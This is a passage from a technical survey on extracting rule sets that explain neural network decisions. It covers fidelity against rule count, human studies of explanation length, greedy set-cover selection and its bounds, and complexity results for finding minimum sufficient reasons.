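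The choice of variables made a much larger difference than the search. On the five tasks with enough common words for a comparison, one internal variable averaged 80.4% fidelity, while 32 variables that test for literal words averaged 74.6%. However, a reader cannot check an internal variable by looking at the text. In one example, the variable "amazing" is active for the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" because the model's activations at "soooo" translate to "amazing". On average, the word a variable is named after appears in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable is active.

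The variables seem to capture more than a decision the model has already made. Gao and colleagues tested this with activations from a middle layer, on film reviews, sentiment and toxicity. Rules with 16 variables from that layer matched the model's final output 83% to 89% of the time, while reading the answer directly from the layer matched it only 55% to 60% of the time.

### How a better method can gain on both counts

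Cavalcante and Rocha compared their method, AXSGC, with LogicXGNN on three graph datasets besides Cora. Both methods extract their rules from a decision tree at most 12 levels deep.

| Dataset | Fidelity, AXSGC | Rules, AXSGC | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules, LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |
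| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |

AXSGC achieves higher fidelity with fewer rules on the three collections of scientific papers, while LogicXGNN needs fewer rules on the artificial graph. These results are consistent with the trade-off between size and fidelity. For a given network and kind of condition, the highest fidelity that any set of k rules can reach never falls as k grows. A method that has reached this limit must add rules to gain fidelity, but one below it can gain fidelity while using fewer rules.

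The function x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂) is a small example. If class 0 is the default, only class 1 needs rules.

| Rules for class 1 | Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0" and "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1" | 2 | 5/8 |
| "x₃ = 1" | 1 | 7/8 |
| "x₃ = 1" and "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1" | 2 | 1 |

Replacing the first set with the second halves the number of rules and raises fidelity. After that, raising fidelity further requires adding a rule. NeuroRule's reward for short rule sets brings the same kind of improvement, because it leads to better sets built from the same conditions.

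The minimum number of rules depends on which conditions the rules can use. For parity, allowing "exactly r of t" conditions cuts 512 rules to five. J-Miner also benefits from different conditions, replacing literal words with internal variables. AXSGC and LogicXGNN use trees of the same maximum depth, so the difference between them also comes mainly from the conditions. Cavalcante and Rocha suggest that, because AXSGC's conditions refer to sufficient reasons, one rule can cover many papers whose reasons share a common core.

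Such gains can move complexity into the conditions, where a count of rules doesn't include it. On PubMed, the 31 rules average 4.2 conditions each, but the sufficient reasons behind those conditions average 629 entries, and the largest has 45,288. The fidelity figures are also a problem, because the conditions already contain information about the answer that the rules are supposed to predict. To compute a paper's sufficient reason, AXSGC starts from the class that the network gave the paper and keeps words that support it. This may explain some of the advantage over LogicXGNN, but the experiments don't show how much.

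### Do people use shorter rule sets better?

Researchers prefer small rule sets because they assume that people can use them better. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption with handwritten rules about which meals and medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would make the recommendation right or wrong. Of the 300 people recruited for this experiment, 128 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

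Each additional line added about one second to the time people took, so they took about eight seconds longer with ten lines than with two. They also rated longer sets as harder to use, but length did not significantly affect how often they answered correctly. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. The practice questions had also screened out the people most likely to make mistakes. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which people predicted a house-price model's outputs less accurately when the explanation was longer.

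A second experiment varied the number of newly defined concepts in the rules. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took, about as much as six additional lines did. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept at each use than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name. Methods that shorten rule sets by introducing new concepts may therefore make them slower to use. A reader of J-Miner's rules must learn what it means for "amazing" to be active, and a count of the variables leaves out that effort.

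Other studies also suggest that length is only part of what matters. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, varied whether an algorithm met the conditions of compactness, availability and alignment. People predicted its behaviour correctly 85% of the time when it met all three and 54% of the time otherwise, so compactness alone was not enough. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the output of a small network using a decision tree, a list of feature weights, or both. People did significantly worse when they had to recall the tree from memory than when they could look at it, but this was not the case for the weights. The tree helped most with data on mushrooms, and the weights with data on wine.

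Whether people prefer shorter explanations depends on what they are asked. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study of scheduling decisions in which 64.1% of participants found an explanation with two items easier to understand than one with three. But in the experiments in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people who were asked which of two rules was more plausible favoured the longer rules on two datasets and did not clearly favour the shorter ones on any. A rule that lists more evidence may look more convincing without being easier to use, so a developer who asks users which explanation they believe could end up with longer rules than one who times users as they work with each explanation.

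For explanations made of visual concepts, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and others in which people were most accurate with at most eight concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and Ramaswamy and others recommended never showing more than 32.

These numbers are far below the size of most rule sets for whole networks. The longest set that Lage and colleagues tested has ten lines, while the shortest exact list from NN2Rules has 182 rules. The experiments therefore give little evidence on whether 77 rules serve a reader better than 318. Few people would read either set in full. A reader with a particular case in mind would look for the rule that applies to it, and the length of that rule probably matters more to them than the number of rules.

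## Choosing a small set of rules greedily

Many methods first collect a long list of candidate rules, then select a few that together cover the data. Yuan and colleagues, for example, train 100 decision trees on a network's answers. Every path down a tree gives a candidate rule, and they keep the ones that meet limits on fidelity, coverage and length. Many of these rules cover the same inputs, so most of the list is redundant.

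Suppose that every candidate rule agrees with the network on all the sample inputs it covers. Any selection of rules that covers the whole sample then has perfect fidelity on it, and the selections differ only in size. Finding the smallest such selection is the set cover problem. Given m inputs and a list of sets, each containing the inputs that one rule covers, the task is to find the fewest sets that together contain all m inputs. With several classes, one can solve a separate problem for each class.

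Set cover is NP-hard, so most methods use a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no rules.
2. Add the rule that covers the most inputs that are still uncovered.
3. Repeat step 2 until no input is left uncovered.

Yuan and colleagues use this algorithm, but stop once every remaining rule would add less than 0.5% of the inputs that the candidates can cover. They call the result the minimal set of rules, but the greedy algorithm does not guarantee a minimum. *CFIRE* (2025), which combines explanations of single decisions into rules for a whole model, also selects its rules with the greedy algorithm.

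### A sample where greedy selection needs too many rules

Suppose a network approves 14 loan applicants, 7 in the north and 7 in the south. Eight have account type A, four have type B and two have type C, and each type is split evenly between the regions. All rejected applicants live in other regions and have other account types. The five rules "if type A, then approved", "if type B, then approved", "if type C, then approved", "if north, then approved" and "if south, then approved" are therefore all correct on the sample. The table shows how many more applicants each rule would cover at each step.

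| Step | Type A | Type B | Type C | North | South | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | Type A |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Type B |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Type C |

The algorithm returns three rules, although the two rules "north" and "south" cover everyone. The first rule it picks covers one more applicant than "north" would have, but leaves applicants in both regions uncovered.

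The example extends to larger samples. Let there be k account types with 2ᵏ, 2ᵏ⁻¹, …, 4 and 2 applicants, each split evenly between the two regions. There are then 2(2ᵏ − 1) applicants, with 2ᵏ − 1 in each region. The largest type has one more applicant than each region, so the algorithm chooses it first. The remaining applicants form the same pattern with k − 1 types, so the algorithm ends up selecting k rules where two are enough. With 2,046 applicants, it selects ten. The ratio k/2 grows without limit, so the algorithm has no constant approximation factor, but the growth is only logarithmic in the sample size.

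A small change in the data can also break this pattern. If two of the eight type A applicants had a fourth account type instead, type A would cover only six people, so the algorithm would start with a region and find the two-rule answer.

The three rules selected in this example are subset-minimal, because each covers applicants that the other two miss. Greedy selection doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three rules cover the inputs {2,3,4,5}, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. The algorithm takes the first rule because it covers the most inputs, then needs the other two to cover inputs 1 and 6, which makes the first rule superfluous. Deleting superfluous rules at the end would fix this, but it couldn't replace the three account-type rules in the earlier example with the two region rules.

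### How far greedy selection can exceed the minimum

We can limit how much larger the greedy set can be than the smallest one by assigning weights to the inputs. Each rule the algorithm adds gives a total weight of 1, in equal shares, to the inputs it newly covers. In the example with 14 applicants, the eight with type A get 1/8 each, the four with type B get 1/4 each, and the two with type C get 1/2 each. The weights add up to three, the number of selected rules.

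Now take any rule R from the smallest possible cover, and suppose it covers d inputs. List these inputs in the order in which the algorithm covered them, and count from the end of the list. Just before the algorithm covered the j-th input from the end, at least j of R's inputs were still uncovered. Adding R would have covered all of them, so the rule that the algorithm preferred must have covered at least j new inputs as well. The j-th input from the end therefore carries a charge of at most 1/j, and all of R's inputs together carry at most

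H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

This sum is the d-th harmonic number, H(d), which is at most 1 + ln d. Together, the rules in the smallest cover contain every input, so their charges add up to at least the number of rules the greedy algorithm selects. If the smallest cover has q rules and no rule covers more than d inputs, the algorithm therefore selects at most q · H(d) rules.

*Align, Then Adapt* (2025), which uses the same algorithm to choose images for a brain-scan study, credits this bound to Johnson (1974) and Lovász (1975). The factor is about 4.28 for sets of 40 elements and about 7.5 for sets of 1,000. For the 14 applicants, H(8) is about 2.72, so the bound allows up to five rules.

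The charges can also give a tighter limit for a particular run. After the algorithm finishes, we total the charges on the inputs that each candidate rule covers. If no total exceeds t and the algorithm chose g rules, the smallest cover has at least g/t rules. In the example, "north" and "south" have totals of 1.5 and the account types have 1 each. The smallest cover therefore has at least 3/1.5 = 2 rules, which is the exact minimum here.

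No fast algorithm can do much better than the greedy method in general. *RandSet* (2026) states that it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) · ln m for any ε above zero, where m is the number of inputs to cover. Uriel Feige proved this threshold in 1998 under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved it in 2013 assuming only P ≠ NP. The greedy factor is at most 1 + ln m, which is close to this limit.

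The hardness result holds even when each rule has one condition and the network is very simple. In any set cover problem, we can treat each element as an input with one binary feature per set, which is 1 if the element belongs to that set. Suppose the network outputs class 1 if at least one feature is 1. Each rule "if feature i is 1, then class 1" is exact, and choosing the fewest rules that cover the sample is the original set cover problem.

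### The bound depends on the candidates and the sample

The harmonic bound compares the greedy result with the smallest cover that the candidate list allows, so a bad list can make the selection look perfect. For example, if the list for the 14 applicants contained only the three account types, the greedy result would be optimal for that list, even though two better rules exist outside it.

A method can select only the rules it first collects as candidates. Yuan and colleagues divide numerical features into a few ranges, by default low, medium and high. They then search each tree from the top and stop along a path at the first rule that meets their limits. This favours short rules with wide coverage but misses more precise rules further down the same path. The limits also let users accept rules with a fidelity of 70% to 90%, and a greedy step that counts only covered inputs ignores differences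 in their accuracy.

The bound also applies only to the inputs in the sample. Suppose the network in the loan example approves only account types A, B and C, and ignores the region. The rules "north" and "south" are then correct for the 14 applicants by coincidence, and they fail for any northern applicant with type D. The longer greedy answer matches the network on every possible input. If the network decides by region instead, the two-rule answer is the one that always matches. Both networks give the same outputs on the sample, so a smaller cover is not always a better description of the network.

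A verifier can settle such doubts for individual rules, though gaps between the selected rules still need a separate check.

### Covering inside a single rule

The same problem arises when choosing the conditions of one rule. A rule that explains a decision about x is built from conditions that x satisfies. It must exclude every opposing case, meaning every sample input that the network assigns to a different class. Each condition excludes the opposing cases that fail it, so the shortest consistent rule is the smallest set of conditions that together exclude all of them.

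For the function x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂) at (1,1,1), with all eight inputs as the sample, the opposing cases are (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0).

| Condition | Opposing cases it excludes |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | (0,0,0) and (0,1,0) |
| x₂ = 1 | (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) |
| x₃ = 1 | All three |

The greedy algorithm picks x₃ = 1 and stops, while deletion can end at {1,2} if it frees x₃ first. But the greedy algorithm also returns three conditions when two would be enough if 14 opposing cases are distributed over five conditions in the same way as the applicants were over five rules.

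Listing every opposing case is only feasible for small input spaces or samples. In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) use the opposing cases in a sample to explain credit-risk models. They solve the set cover problem exactly with integer programming. Their method needs only the model's predictions, so it works for any model. Contrastive sets lead to a similar covering problem without a sample.

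In an earlier paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), Chen, Lin and colleagues explained a model trained on about 10,000 credit records from FICO, the credit-scoring company. One rule covers 700 people whose external risk estimate is below 63 and whose revolving credit burden is above 73. The model predicts a high risk of default for all of them. The computation took less than seven seconds for each record, so an NP-hard problem can still be solved quickly at this scale.

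The shortest rules had 2.9 conditions on average, but some applied to very few people. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked for rules with more support, which is coverage expressed as the number of sample cases that meet a rule's conditions. They searched for the rule with the largest support among those with at most a given number of conditions. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) calls the first task minimum complexity and the second maximum support. The table shows the results of allowing each rule up to two conditions more than its minimum.

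| Rule chosen for each record | Average number of conditions | Records whose rule has support below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Largest support at the shortest length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Largest support, up to one extra condition | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Largest support, up to two extra conditions | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Choosing well among equally short rules halved the share of rules with low support without making them longer. Increasing support further required longer rules. Adding a condition to an existing rule never widens it, but a different, longer rule can have more support if it combines several mild conditions in place of a few strict ones. One of the paper's three-condition rules, for example, covers 990 people.

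Support matters because these rules are unproven. Chen and colleagues call a rule globally consistent if it has no exception in the dataset, but a new applicant can still be an exception. If a rule were fixed in advance and had no exceptions in 700 random cases, we could be 95% confident that its exception rate was below about 0.4%. With only nine cases, that limit would rise to about 28%. Both limits are too optimistic here because the search used the same cases to choose the rules.

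*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) uses the covering view for the opposite purpose, adding conditions so that a rule applies to as few cases as possible. A rule doesn't apply to a case that fails even one of its conditions, so the added conditions should together exclude as many cases as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a fixed number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible.

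### Scores that combine coverage, errors and size

When candidate rules make mistakes, a method has to weigh coverage against errors. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, express the common approach in a short formula. Among all sets E of at most α candidate rules, choose the one that maximizes

λ · cover(E) − disagree(E)

Here cover(E) is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies, and disagree(E) is the sum, over all rules, of the share of inputs that the rule covers but the network assigns to a different class. The weight λ sets the importance of coverage and is 5 in the experiments. A rule that covers only inputs that no chosen rule covers yet therefore raises the score even if it is wrong about all of them, because each input adds five times as much for coverage as it subtracts for the error. Only the limit on the number of rules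 works against such a rule, since another candidate may raise the score more and take its place.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, use a longer score with seven weighted terms. It rewards a rule set for

- having few rules
- having few conditions in total
- having little overlap between rules for the same class
- having little overlap between rules for different classes
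- having at least one rule for each class
- making few errors
- covering many inputs with at least one correct rule

The last term counts only inputs that a rule covers and labels correctly. Overlap counts against a set because conflicting rules need a tie-breaking convention. The candidates are combinations of conditions that at least 1% of the data satisfy, which excludes rules about rarer groups.

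These decision sets predict the labels in the data. BETA, by Lakkaraju and Caruana, adapts the score to explain an existing model by counting disagreements with the model's answers. Its rules have two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as people who smoke, and inner rules describe how the model classifies members of that group. Users can choose the features that define the groups, and they set limits on the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of the longest condition.

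Both scores are submodular, but neither is monotone, because adding a rule can lower the score through errors or overlap. A method that only adds rules can't correct an early choice, so both papers use local search, which can also remove them. For decision sets, the algorithm is called smooth local search:

1. Start with an empty set A.
2. Draw many random sets of candidates, in which each rule in A appears with probability 2/3 and every other rule with probability 1/3.
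3. Estimate how much each candidate raises or lowers the score of these random sets, on average.
4. Add a rule to A if it clearly raises the score, or remove one that clearly lowers it, and go back to step 2. Stop when no such change remains.
5. Return a random set based on A.

The algorithm runs twice with different settings for the last step, and the better result has an expected score of at least about 2/5 of the maximum. BETA's local search removes or exchanges rules as long as each change improves the score enough, which guarantees a score of at least about 1/5 of the maximum.

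These fractions guarantee little about the quality of the rules. The theorems require a score that never becomes negative, so both methods subtract each penalty from its largest possible value. An empty rule set has no penalties, so it receives all of these largest values. With 1,000 inputs, 100 combinations of at most four conditions each, two classes, and equal weights, the seven-term score gives an empty set 20,100,500 points. Covering every input correctly and having a rule for each class could add only 1,002 more. The empty set therefore reaches at least 99.995% of the maximum, far more than the guaranteed 2/5. The guarantee would rule out the empty set only if correct coverage had a weight more than 30,000 times as large as the others.

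As Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani remark, adding a constant to every rule set's score doesn't change which one is best, but it does change which ones come within a given fraction of the best score.

The guarantee for decision sets also doesn't limit the number of rules. The first run's final step includes each candidate with a probability of at least 1/3, so with 1,000 candidates it returns more than 300 rules on average. The second run returns the candidates outside A, so it returns few rules only if A contains nearly all the candidates.

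BETA's guarantee has another gap. Its theorem applies only when the constraints are matroids, which means that whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, some rule from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the constraints. Lakkaraju and Caruana state that all their limits have this property, but the limit on the number of groups does not. If only one group is allowed, a set with one rule about smokers and a set with two rules about athletes are both permitted, but neither rule about athletes can be added to the set about smokers.

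The scores can still lead to good rule sets in practice. On records of about 150,000 patients, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec obtained 12 rules averaging 3.17 conditions each, while CN2, an older greedy method, produced 38 rules averaging 9.78. The smaller set left about as many patients uncovered (13% against 14%) but was somewhat worse at predicting diagnoses, with an AUC of 61.2 against 64.8. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.) This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local search, because the two methods also optimize different things.

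A high score on the sample may not carry over to other data. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani tested this on a five-layer network using MUSE, which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed as a successor to BETA. They built explanations with data from one state, school district or county and measured fidelity on data from another. They also tested their own method, ROPE, which counts a disagreement if the rule's class is wrong for any of several slightly shifted copies of an input. The table compares MUSE with the version of ROPE that builds a single decision set.

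| Data | MUSE, original data | MUSE, new data | ROPE, original data | ROPE, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions | 75% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| School records | 66% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Health records | 79% | 61% | 73% | 69% |

MUSE has higher fidelity than ROPE on the data used to build the rules but lower fidelity on other data. A search that came closer to the best score on the original data might not have helped MUSE, because that score doesn't measure fidelity on new data.

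### Greedy and exact selection compared

The harmonic bound describes the worst case, and an experiment can show how much greedy selection loses on real data. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with many explanations of single decisions and selects a few to describe the whole model. Its main tests use linear models, such as those from LIME, instead of rules. An explanation covers an input if its prediction for that input is close enough to the output of the model being explained.

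The number of explanations is fixed in advance, so this is a maximum coverage problem. Coverage is monotone and submodular, which means that each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best coverage that k explanations can achieve. After k steps, greedy selection reaches at least a share

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of that best coverage. For k = 5 this is about 67%, and for large k it approaches 63%. In the loan example, two greedy rules cover 12 of the 14 applicants, or 86% of what "north" and "south" cover, while the guarantee for k = 2 is 75%.

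To find the true optimum, Seppäläinen and colleagues limited the comparison to 100 inputs and selected five of 100 LIME explanations, which leaves about 75 million possible selections. On four datasets, greedy selection covered 78% to 86% of the inputs and the best selection covered 80% to 87%. On average, greedy selection reached 97% to 99% of the optimal coverage, much more than the guaranteed 67%.

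Greedy selection came less close to the optimum when the aim was to minimize the average error, with each input using whichever of the five explanations fits it best. On the data used for the selection, its error averaged between 1.25 and 2.08 times the optimum, depending on the dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the reduction in error from a starting value. If the error starts at 1 and the best selection lowers it to 0.1, greedy selection only has to lower it to about 0.43. The gap was smaller on new data, where the ratio of 2.08 fell to 1.2, so the exact search had partly overfitted the sample.

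Greedy selection took seconds, while an integer-programming method and GLocalX, which merges rules, needed hundreds or thousands of seconds on the same hardware. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that, on new data, five explanations often matched or beat the fidelity of a full set of 500.

The evidence for rules is weaker. Seppäläinen and colleagues also tried rules from LORE, a method that generates random inputs near a case and fits a small decision tree to them. All the selection methods matched the full rule set with very few rules, but the rules predicted the model's outputs poorly, so they draw little from the comparison. In the exact comparison, they also fixed the number of explanations at five and measured the lost coverage, not how many more explanations greedy selection needs to reach the same coverage. A small loss of coverage can correspond to a large difference in that number.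 In the extended loan example with 2,046 applicants, five greedy rules cover 97% of the applicants, but covering the last 3% takes five more.

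## Why finding the smallest explanation is hard

Each example in which deletion, growing or greedy selection returns too many features or rules shows only that one method fails, so it does not rule out another that finds the smallest explanation of every network. A different method often avoids the mistake in a given example. For x₁₀₁ OR (x₁ AND … AND x₁₀₀) at the input of all ones, deletion can return 100 features, but a method that first tests every feature on its own finds {101} after at most 101 verification queries.

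A hardness theorem applies to every fast (polynomial-time) method, including those not yet invented. If the unproved assumption it rests on (usually P ≠ NP) is true, each such method fails to find the smallest explanation for some networks. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how common such networks are in practice.

### "There is" followed by "for all"

As a yes-or-no question, the problem reads: is there a set S of at most k features such that, for all values of the other features, the class stays the same? In symbols:

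∃S with |S| ≤ k, ∀z: f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x)

A method that finds the smallest explanation also answers this question for every k, so finding the explanation is at least as hard.

The natural certificate for a "yes" answer is S itself. But checking S means proving that a rule always holds, which is co-NP-complete for networks, so the question belongs to a larger class, Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p"). A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if a program can check certificates for its "yes" answers in polynomial time with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly solves any problem in NP. A perfect verifier that never timed out would be such an oracle. In the question, "there is" corresponds to the certificate and "for all" to the oracle call.

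Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and co-NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger than either. Its hardest problems are called Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and a better verifier alone would not make them easy. With a perfect verifier, deletion finds a subset-minimal explanation in n queries. But if finding a minimum explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and some method could do it in polynomially many queries, then every problem in Σ₂ᵖ could be solved in polynomial time with that verifier, which most researchers also consider unlikely.

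Even if a greedy method happens to return a minimum explanation, we have no quick way to prove that it is one. We would have to show that every smaller set of features has an exception. For a VeriX explanation with 180 of 784 pixels, that means ruling out every set of 179 pixels. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ such sets, although one exception can rule out many of them at once.

### Networks, trees and perceptrons

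Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, analyzed how hard this problem is for three kinds of model with binary features. The simplest is the perceptron, a network without hidden layers, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. The table also includes the related problems of checking whether a given set of features is sufficient and finding the fewest features that must be altered to change the class.

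| Model | Checking a given set | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest change of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Network with hidden ReLU layers | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

The hardness results for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers, so using shallower networks does not avoid the hardness. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended the Σ₂ᵖ result to continuous features.

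Replacing a network with a decision tree makes it fast to check whether a rule holds for all the inputs it covers. Finding the shortest rule is still hard, and the difficulty lies entirely in choosing which conditions to include.

### How a choice of supervisors becomes a decision tree

Barceló and colleagues prove the result for trees by starting from a known NP-complete problem about directed graphs without cycles. In an office version of the problem, some people supervise others, and nobody supervises themselves, even indirectly. The task is to pick as few people as possible so that everyone else has a direct supervisor among those picked.

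Suppose person 1 supervises 2 and 3, and person 3 supervises 4. Person 1 has no supervisor, so we must pick person 1. This covers 2 and 3, because we have picked their supervisor. To cover person 4, we must also pick either person 4 or their supervisor, person 3. The smallest groups are {1,3} and {1,4}.

We can turn this into a decision tree by giving each person a feature that is 0 or 1. The tree tests the features from the last person to the first and stops when a feature is 0. It then tests the features of that person's supervisors and outputs class 1 if at least one of them is 1.

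| First 0 found at | Output |
|---|---|
| Person 4 | Class 1 if x₃ = 1, otherwise class 0 |
| Person 3 | Class 1 if x₁ = 1, otherwise class 0 |
| Person 2 | Class 1 if x₁ = 1, otherwise class 0 |
| Person 1 | Class 0 |
| Nobody | Class 1 |

At the input of all ones, the tree outputs class 1. Fixing features 1 and 3 guarantees this class, because a 0 can then occur only at person 2 or 4, and each has a supervisor fixed at 1. Fixing features 1 and 2 is not enough. If x₃ and x₄ are both 0, the tree stops at person 4 and outputs class 0 because x₃ = 0.

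The same argument works for any office. If everyone outside S has a supervisor in S, the tree always finds a 1 among the supervisors. If someone outside S has no supervisor in S, setting that person and all their supervisors to 0 and everyone later in the order to 1 makes the tree reach this person and output class 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the groups that solve the office problem. The tree has about as many tests as there are people and supervision links combined, so a fast method for finding the smallest explanation of a tree's output would also solve the office problem quickly.

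### What happens when there is nothing to choose

For trees, checking whether a feature can be removed safely is easy, but choosing which features to keep is still hard. If we instead ask which features a function needs over all combinations of values, only one set is subset-minimal, so there is no choice to make. But Simas shows that when a circuit describes the function, deciding whether a single feature can be removed safely is co-NP-complete, even if the function has only two possible outputs.

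If some combinations of values cannot occur, there is again a choice to make. Simas proves that it is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some set within a given size limit is enough.

### Networks and the shortest rule set

For networks, Barceló and colleagues start from a problem about rule sets that Christopher Umans had proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given a set of rules for class 1, with class 0 as the default, the problem is to decide whether some k of the conditions in the last rule guarantee class 1 by themselves. This can happen because other rules may cover the remaining cases. For example, if the rules are "x₂ = 0" and "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1", then x₁ = 1 is enough, because the first rule applies when x₂ = 0 and the second applies when x₂ = 1.

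A network can reproduce any such rule set. For values of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "x₁ and … and xₙ". Combining these two operations gives "or".

The remaining obstacle is that a sufficient reason may fix features that do not occur in the last rule. Barceló and colleagues therefore make k + 1 copies of every such feature and build one version of the rule set from each group of copies. The network outputs class 1 only if all the versions do. An explanation with at most k features leaves at least one group of copies untouched, so fixing copied features cannot help make it sufficient. The network then has a sufficient reason of at most k features exactly when k conditions of the last rule are enough.

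Umans also proved in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants* (2001) that deciding whether a rule set in disjunctive normal form (DNF) has an equivalent one of at most a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In DNF, the conditions within each rule are joined by "and", and the rules are joined by "or". The question has the same form as before: is there a shorter rule set that agrees with the original for all inputs?

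Finding the smallest explanation therefore remains hard even with exact rules extracted from the network. NN2Rules produced 12,802 exact rules for the Adult dataset. Reducing such a list to the shortest equivalent one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, although this particular list may be easy to shorten.

### Near-minimum explanations are hard to guarantee too

A fast method might miss the smallest explanation but still guarantee one close to it in size. Keeping all n features is always sufficient, and if the smallest explanation has at least one feature, this is at most n times as large. A useful guarantee would therefore need an approximation factor far below n.

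Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding an exact sufficient reason for a network's output that is guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for every ε > 0, where n is the number of input features. For an image of 784 pixels, the square root of n is 28, but the theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't show that 28 is the limit for images of this size.

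The square root comes from copying features. Umans showed that the problem about the last rule is hard to approximate within n^(1 − ε), where n is the number of variables. Copying can raise the number of features to about n², so a limit close to n is only about the square root of the number of features. The weaker limit may therefore result from the method of proof, not from the problem being easier.

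To check a rule that may have exceptions, a program has to count inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied the smallest δ-sufficient reasons of Boolean circuits, which networks can imitate. They prove that deciding whether a circuit has such a reason with at most k features is complete for a class called NP^PP. This class resembles Σ₂ᵖ, except that the oracle answers questions such as whether more than half of all inputs have class 1. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states the result for every δ that is at least 1/2 and less than 1.

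Wäldchen and colleagues also examined an easier version of the problem. A set of features must pass the check if it keeps the class with probability at least δ and must fail if that probability is at most δ − γ. Either answer is acceptable in between. Random sampling can then check each set quickly, but choosing a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1 − α) of the smallest size for any α above zero, where d is the number of features.

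*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* extends limits of this kind to trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

### What a single baseline input rules out

The problem stays hard even if checking a set takes only one run of the network. Suppose every feature outside S takes its value from one fixed baseline input, here all zeros. Let φ be a logical formula over x₁, …, xₙ that is false when all the variables are 1. The network computes

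φ OR (x₁ AND … AND xₙ)

When every feature is 1, the second part makes the output class 1. If any feature changes to 0, the second part is false, so the class stays the same only if φ is true. A set smaller than the full set is therefore sufficient exactly when some assignment makes φ true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) uses an early form of this construction for random forests, boosted trees and several other models.

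In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues use the construction to argue that no bounded approximation is possible for single decisions, even when the dataset consists of one baseline input. This claim is too strong when the explanation is a sufficient reason, because their proof relies on it being hard to decide whether a sufficient reason exists, and the set of all n features always is one. Their construction shows only that it is hard to tell whether the smallest sufficient reason has n features or at most n − 1. That excludes approximation factors below n/(n − 1), which is about 1.11 for ten features.

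A small change to the construction gives a much stronger limit. Add m new features that occur only in the second part:

φ OR (x₁ AND … AND xₙ AND y₁ AND … AND yₘ)

If no assignment makes φ true, the smallest explanation contains all n + m features. Otherwise it contains at most n − 1, because the m new features can be dropped. With n = 10 and m = 990, the minimum is either 1,000 or at most 9. A method guaranteed to return an explanation no more than 100 times the minimum size would return at most 900 features in the second case, so the size of its answer would show whether any assignment makes φ true.

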